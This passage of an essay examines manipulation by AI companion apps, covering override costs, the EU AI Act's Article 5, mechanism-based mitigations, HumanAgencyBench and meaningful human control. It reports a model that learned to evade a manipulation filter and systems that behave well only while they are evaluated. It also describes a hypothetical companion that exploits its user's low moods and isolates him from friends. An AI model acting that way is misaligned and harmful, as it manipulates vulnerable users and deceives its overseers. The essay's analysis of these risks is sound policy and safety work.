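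In Kim's simulations, these rules cut the rate at which the system contradicted users from 32.4% to 14.1%, and the rate at which it repeated a mistake after a correction from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system also handed about 70% of decisions back to the user, which Kim regards as respect rather than a flaw. But a system that asserts less will contradict people less even if it understands them no better, and people asked about their feelings several times an evening may start tapping "yes" just to dismiss the question. Kim planned a study with 48 people but had not yet run it when the results appeared.

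Asking the user is also risky when the system makes money from conversation. The companion already sends messages like "Are you sure you're all right?" at 23.40. Kim's design includes a machine-readable contract that can cap interruptions and list the emotions a system may ask about, and a companion would need both limits.

### Who sets the weights

Kim's account does not specify who chooses *w* and *m*. The maker is the obvious choice but also the worst, because it could set *w* to 0.05, let the app contradict its user, and still truthfully advertise that the system has an override cost. Users could set the weights through the contract, but after three months of growing attachment to the app, some would probably set them to zero.

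A regulator could require a minimum *w*, but its effect would depend on how the company scaled the other penalties. If the company counted a wrong reading as 10 instead of 1 and raised the penalty for asking in proportion, a *w* of 0.2 would no longer stop the app from contradicting its user. The regulator would do better to limit something outsiders can measure, such as how often a system repeats a reading after the user has corrected it.

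Another question for the proposal is why a very accurate system should defer at all. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, objects that Kim's model takes the chance of a user rejecting a label as given and does not address how much of the uncertainty better measurement could remove. Some disagreement about the emotion in a message remains however many people label it, but a few labels may not show it. If 70% of people would call a message sad and 30% would call it tired, three randomly chosen people will all agree 37% of the time, and the message will then look unambiguous. Inoshita argues that a system confident in its label has not recovered the meaning of the emotion, and so should not have the final word on it.

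Disagreement among outside observers is a good reason to distrust a reading of "94% sad", but it does not show that the person is right. This argument also implies that a system could have some authority wherever observers hardly disagree. Kim rejects that implication in *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, arguing that people's standing to interpret their own feelings should not depend on whether a measured uncertainty exceeds some threshold. On this view, accuracy may justify a question or a warning, but the power to act on a reading has to come from a legitimate procedure. That seems a firmer basis for an override, because it holds even when every reading is correct.

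### Whether a system can detect manipulation

The manipulation penalty works only if something can recognise manipulation. The override cost cannot replace it, because a companion can avoid that cost completely by agreeing with its user. If the user writes that he is tired, the companion might answer, "Nobody else notices how tired you are." The reply accepts what he reported and adds a grievance against his friends. In *Interpretive Authority*, Kim acknowledges that a system can become hard to refuse in this way, because repeated, fluent replies make other interpretations less available. *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* likewise distinguishes contradicting a person from gradually smoothing over what they meant.

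A high override penalty could encourage sycophancy if designers applied it too widely. In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs most often came from a model emphatically agreeing with what users already suspected. The penalty should therefore cover only what people report about their feelings. For example, a system should accept that a man feels watched without accepting that his neighbours are watching him.

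Manipulation is easier to detect when it is blatant. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, AI judges could identify open encouragement of drug use but often failed to notice when a reply left out risks or made discouraging remarks about a trip. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is broader, with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Measuring both is sensible because people may be influenced by a harmless-looking reply even when obvious tactics have no effect on them. But a change in behaviour does not prove manipulation, since good advice can also change what people do.

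Using a detector as a penalty during training can also teach a model to evade the detector. The booking model learned to stop telling the lies that the filter caught and to steer users in ways the filter missed. A companion penalised for using any plea on a list might similarly learn to end each night with an unfinished story. Its maker could keep some detectors out of training and use them only for testing, which would at least show whether the model had learned to avoid manipulation in general or only the kinds on the list.

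## Protections that work without the user acting

An override does nothing until someone uses it. After three months, the user of the late-night companion app has not noticed how it times its messages, and he would not want to stop them if he had. Only limits on the influence itself can protect him. Legislators can ban some kinds of influence, and developers can train systems not to use them. A company can make someone responsible for what its system learns, and outsiders can filter or inspect what it sends. All of these measures replace the user's judgment with someone else's, and some adults will reasonably object.

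### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, and Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
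3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also plausibly cause the distortion, and the distortion must plausibly cause the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this causal link as a fifth condition in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

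If its maker sold the late-night companion in Europe, the companion would meet the condition about the market and probably the one about techniques. The maker could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the late messages, because the Commission reads the ban as covering systems that learn manipulation from their training data or from human feedback. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it applies to open pleading, which Susser and colleagues would not call manipulation. The message at 23.40 is close to one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, in which an advertising system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The maker could still argue that the manipulation was "merely incidental", but that defence fails if significant harm was reasonably likely and the maker took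 no appropriate steps to prevent it.

The law's test for distorted behaviour protects the user more than Saghai's original test, which gives little protection to someone who now looks forward to the messages. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. The companion's user doesn't know about those effects, so his decision isn't informed, even if he is content. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider one individual's reaction where the influence is highly personalised.

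The condition about harm is much harder to meet. The Commission gives one example of a companion app that meets it and one that does not. The first imitates human emotion and makes its users dependent, to the point where it may cause suicidal behaviour. The second is humanlike, sensitive to mood and keeps users more engaged, but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The late-night companion's user is somewhere between the two, since he is attached and short of sleep but not in danger.

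He could point out that, under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time and short-lived effects count for more when they occur often. The maker could reply that he was lonely before he installed the app, and deny responsibility for troubles in his life that it could not have foreseen. But the app asked him about loneliness and sleep when he signed up, which weakens that reply.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, objects that this threshold indirectly permits manipulation up to a certain point. That is true, but some threshold seems sensible for a rule that carries the Act's heaviest fines, provided another law covers the milder cases. BEUC doubts that one does, because EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling but, in BEUC's view, does not properly cover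 manipulation through a product's design.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, without requiring proof that they could not make an informed decision. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, though a case about lonely people could still succeed under Article 5(1)(a). BEUC finds the exclusion odd, since lonely people are among those companion apps target most.

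### How the ban is enforced

Fines for breaking Article 5 reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, and anyone may complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this system as highly fragmented and decentralised. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* that its guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

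The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European action that BEUC cites against a companion app relied on a different law. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not properly verify users' ages. Regulators may well deal with other companion apps in the same way, because they can confirm within minutes that an age check is missing, while significant psychological harm may take years to prove.

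The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, adds further prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's guidelines do not cover these prohibitions, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Targeting the way a system persuades

Developers can act before any harm occurs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers focus on how a system persuades people. The paper distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making.

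Rational persuasion and manipulation can both lead to harm. A chatbot might use good arguments to persuade someone to count calories, which could help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues call the second result an outcome harm. Manipulation also causes what they call process harm, because it bypasses or counters a person's judgment whatever the result. They focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people and because developers already have policies against outcomes such as self-harm.

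The AI Act's ban depends on outcomes. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not banned, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, the chatbot may still do process harm, meaning harm from the way it influences people. Their approach seems better here, since a developer can ask smokers whether they want subliminal help.

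They group the features that make a system persuasive under six mechanisms. Applied to the late-night companion, these might lead to the following changes:

| Mechanism | In the late-night companion | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | It flatters the user and claims to need him | Train it not to claim needs |
| Anthropomorphism | "I keep thinking about you" implies an inner life | Remove claims about what it does between chats |
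| Personalisation | It uses his history and inferred mood | Use them to answer him, but not to decide when to write |
| Deception and lack of transparency | It gives a false reason for writing | Give the real reason |
| Manipulative strategies | It turns him against his friends | Block such replies before he sees them |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Its suggested replies all continue the chat | Include "Good night" |

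El-Sayed and colleagues consider some of the six mechanisms riskier than others. Rapport and humanlike design carry some risk of process harm, because they can suggest feelings that the system does not have. Personalisation carries little risk by itself, because fitting reasons to the listener is part of persuading well. For example, someone with a history of burnout deserves different arguments for taking a break than someone without that history. But knowing that a person is anxious also makes scaremongering more effective against them, so a developer has to examine the mechanisms in combination.

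The paper surveys several remedies, including instructions to avoid manipulation, classifiers that detect it and training from human feedback, but leaves implementing them to later work. The training experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues give some reason for caution, since their model learned forms of manipulation that a filter was less likely to catch. El-Sayed and colleagues also treat the timing of a message as a circumstance that makes people easier to persuade, rather than as one of the mechanisms. This leaves a gap for the companion, because if a separate program decides when to send messages, a developer could remove every manipulative sentence from the model's replies and the app could still write to people when they are low.

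### Testing whether a chatbot supports agency

Avoiding manipulation is only part of respecting a user. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots also support people's agency. They used language models to write 3,000 requests from simulated users and to score 25 models' replies on six behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What scores well |
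|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | Helping on the user's terms |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | Correcting it without being asked |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and intends to act on the answer | Leaving the decision to the user |
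| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Guiding questions |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Explaining the model's limits and the risk of dependence |

Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a student wanted help working out why a statistic kept falling, but did not want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment, asked guiding questions and kept all 10 points. Claude 3 Haiku gave the explanation. It lost 7, 5, 4 and 2 points for its faults, 18 in total, so it scored zero.

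Support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the least supportive at avoiding value manipulation. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support agency more. This is understandable because the behaviours call for different responses. A model has to go along with a user's enthusiasm for palindromes, but push back when a user has the facts wrong or wants it to decide whether they should quit their job.

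Some of the scoring is debatable. A chatbot that tells the palindrome enthusiast how much money he is giving up may be steering him or giving him a fact he would want. A good friend would probably mention the cost once and then help. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about what supports agency, and discourage developers from treating the benchmark as a score to maximise. The benchmark also tests replies to single requests, so it would not detect an attachment that a companion builds over three months.

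Some developers have published rules of their own. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. Claude should provide emotional support to people who seek it, while caring whether they have other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec instructing its models to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

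Anthropic's rule about reflection resembles Frankfurt's test of whether a desire is a person's own. It has the same weakness, because the companion app's user might endorse an attachment that the app produced. OpenAI's rule is easier for outsiders to check because it concerns whether a model discourages someone from seeing friends. But a published rule is only evidence of what a company intends. Outsiders still need to test what its models do, and the company can change the rule at any time.

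### Who is in control when the system changes its user

The theory of meaningful human control offers a way to decide who should answer for a system's behaviour. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's decision to kill. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions:

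- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it acts differently when those reasons change.
- **Tracing:** someone involved in designing or using the system understands it and its social significance, and can reasonably take responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to act at the time. A drunk driver who crashes has little control over the car, but we can trace the crash to an earlier decision to drink and then drive. Similarly, a system can be under meaningful control while its user is asleep.

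*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI assistants that might manage a person's calendar, buy plane tickets or negotiate contracts. It derives four requirements. Users should know what the assistant must and must not do. They should be able to understand its actions and ask about them. They or someone else should be able to monitor its decisions and step in. Users should also know where its course of action is leading.

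An assistant could act on what users want now or on what they would want with more time and knowledge. The second approach may serve them better, but it makes the assistant's mistakes harder for them to notice, and they might accept a bad result because they assume the assistant knows best. An assistant that acts on their current wishes is easier to understand but may keep them in a poor routine.

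The companion creates a further problem because it changes the reasons it is supposed to track. Suppose that in January its user wants to be asleep by eleven. If the app messages him at 23.40, it is not responding to his reasons, so it fails the tracking condition. By April he looks forward to the message, and the app now seems to pass, though its behaviour hasn't changed. The condition therefore has to exclude reasons that the system itself produced, or at least give them less weight. That requires some idea of what he would have wanted without the app, a baseline that Carroll and colleagues also found hard to specify.

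Tracing is more useful here. The drunk driver knew what alcohol does, but the companion's user did not know that the app would learn when he was low. The trace should therefore lead to whoever chose to reward the app for minutes of conversation, rather than to the user's decision to install it. That person may not know what the app has learned either, in which case nobody meets the condition and the app is not under meaningful human control, even if its off switch works well.

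A company could fix this by appointing someone to approve the system's objective, regularly review which messages it sends to whom and when, and stop it if necessary. The user would still not have control. Kuilman and colleagues point out that the theory requires only that somebody has control, not that the user does. In their example, an assistant leaves plane tickets out of someone's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh his wish to arrive quickly. The assistant may be under meaningful control even though he doesn't control it.

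### Filters and auditors from outside

Users who distrust the company's judgment, and their own late at night, could hand some control to a third party. The social network Bluesky already works partly this way. Anyone can build a feed for others to subscribe to. When a subscriber opens the feed, Bluesky gets a list of posts from the builder's server and displays them. Independent services can also label posts, and their subscribers decide whether a label hides a post or adds a warning.

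Subscribers have to act only once, so they don't need to notice each attempt to influence them. They also get more choice than European law requires, because the Digital Services Act guarantees a feed not based on profiling, but the platform still provides it. However, whoever builds a feed may want attention or political influence as much as the platform does. A flat subscription fee would at least remove the financial reason to keep people scrolling.

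A similar filter for companion apps could hold back messages after 23.00 or remove pleas to stay. It would have to read some of people's most private conversations, so it should preferably run on the user's own phone. The app's maker would also have to give it access, and a company that earns money from long conversations is unlikely to do that unless a law requires it.

Outside auditors help even people who never choose a filter. For its report, BEUC had testers pose as three vulnerable users over six weeks, each talking to a different AI companion in sessions of about half an hour. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI refused to register anyone who gave an age below their limits, but then accepted the same email address with a higher age, whereas Replika blocked the address. When testers hinted during a chat that they were younger than they had declared, Replika asked them to confirm that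 they were over 18, while the other two carried on.

Tests like these are cheap and can reveal a lot, but they cannot show what an app rewards or whether it singles out people in a low mood. Auditors need the company's records to find that out. The Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By BEUC's figures, Replika has about 40 million total users worldwide and Character.AI has about 20 million a month, so neither would reach that threshold.

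Auditors could also publish ratings of companion apps, as Euro NCAP does for car safety. They might score how an app responds when a user says goodbye, and whether it sends more messages to users who seem unhappy. The Commission's guidelines mention that a system can cheat by learning to recognise an evaluation and behaving well until it is over. Auditors should therefore compare their test accounts with a random sample of real use, with the users' permission.

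### When protection becomes paternalism

A man who enjoys hearing from his AI companion at 23.40 may ask why anyone else should be able to stop it. He is an adult and has broken no law. The people who want to protect him have never met him and may be wrong about what is good for him.

One reply is that some protections leave his choices open and only improve his ability to make them. If a law stops the app from secretly timing messages to his low moods, he can still ask for a message every night at 23.40. Similarly, the Commission does not consider it manipulative for a language-learning app to use subliminal techniques if the app is open about them and users freely agree.

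Defenders of these protections also point out that somebody has to choose a default. The maker chose to turn late messages on before the user opened the app. If a regulator requires them to be off until the user asks for them, the regulator's default replaces the maker's, and the user is as free to decide as before. This is a good argument for changing a default, but it does not justify removing an option. Forbidding companions from messaging anyone after 23.00 would need a stronger argument, and banning companions would need a much stronger one.

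The objection is most convincing when a protection takes away something that adults value. Figueroa (2026) mentions women who suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" closed abruptly. Xu and colleagues argue against restricting emotional conversation for everyone, because companions have given isolated people meaningful support and, in some documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts in students who had no one else to talk to. People who lose a regulated companion may also turn to freely available models or role-play communities, where nobody can see what happens to them.

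HumanAgencyBench raises the same difficulty in a milder form. A chatbot scores badly on social boundaries if it agrees to be someone's companion, though Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that some people would consider this appropriate for a model built as a companion. A general assistant may have good reason to decline, but if a companion app turned down every adult who wanted companionship, its developer would be putting their own idea of a good life ahead of the users'.

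Restricting only vulnerable adults does not avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues describe a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is grieving for a spouse. If there are separate rules for old, ill and isolated people, a cautious system will apply the strictest and may withdraw warmth from someone who badly needs it. For children, however, Xu and colleagues accept age as a reason for stronger protection from the start, because a companion may shape what children expect from relationships before they can question it, and the conversation may not reveal this.

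The objection is also weaker when the user's choices harm other people. In a case Figueroa cites, a married man spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend in an app, and his wife found out. If the money was partly hers, he cannot defend the spending simply as his own choice. A monthly spending cap that he could raise only after a delay would protect them both while letting him keep using the app.

China's rules go further and may require companies to contact a guardian or emergency contact in cases involving self-harm, suicide or serious financial loss, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*. A call that prevents a suicide is easy to justify because the person may later be glad to be alive. It is harder to justify a call about money, since a relative could learn of the user's private attachment to a chatbot and mock it. Letting adults choose the contact at sign-up and decide what the company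 may disclose would remove much of this difficulty.
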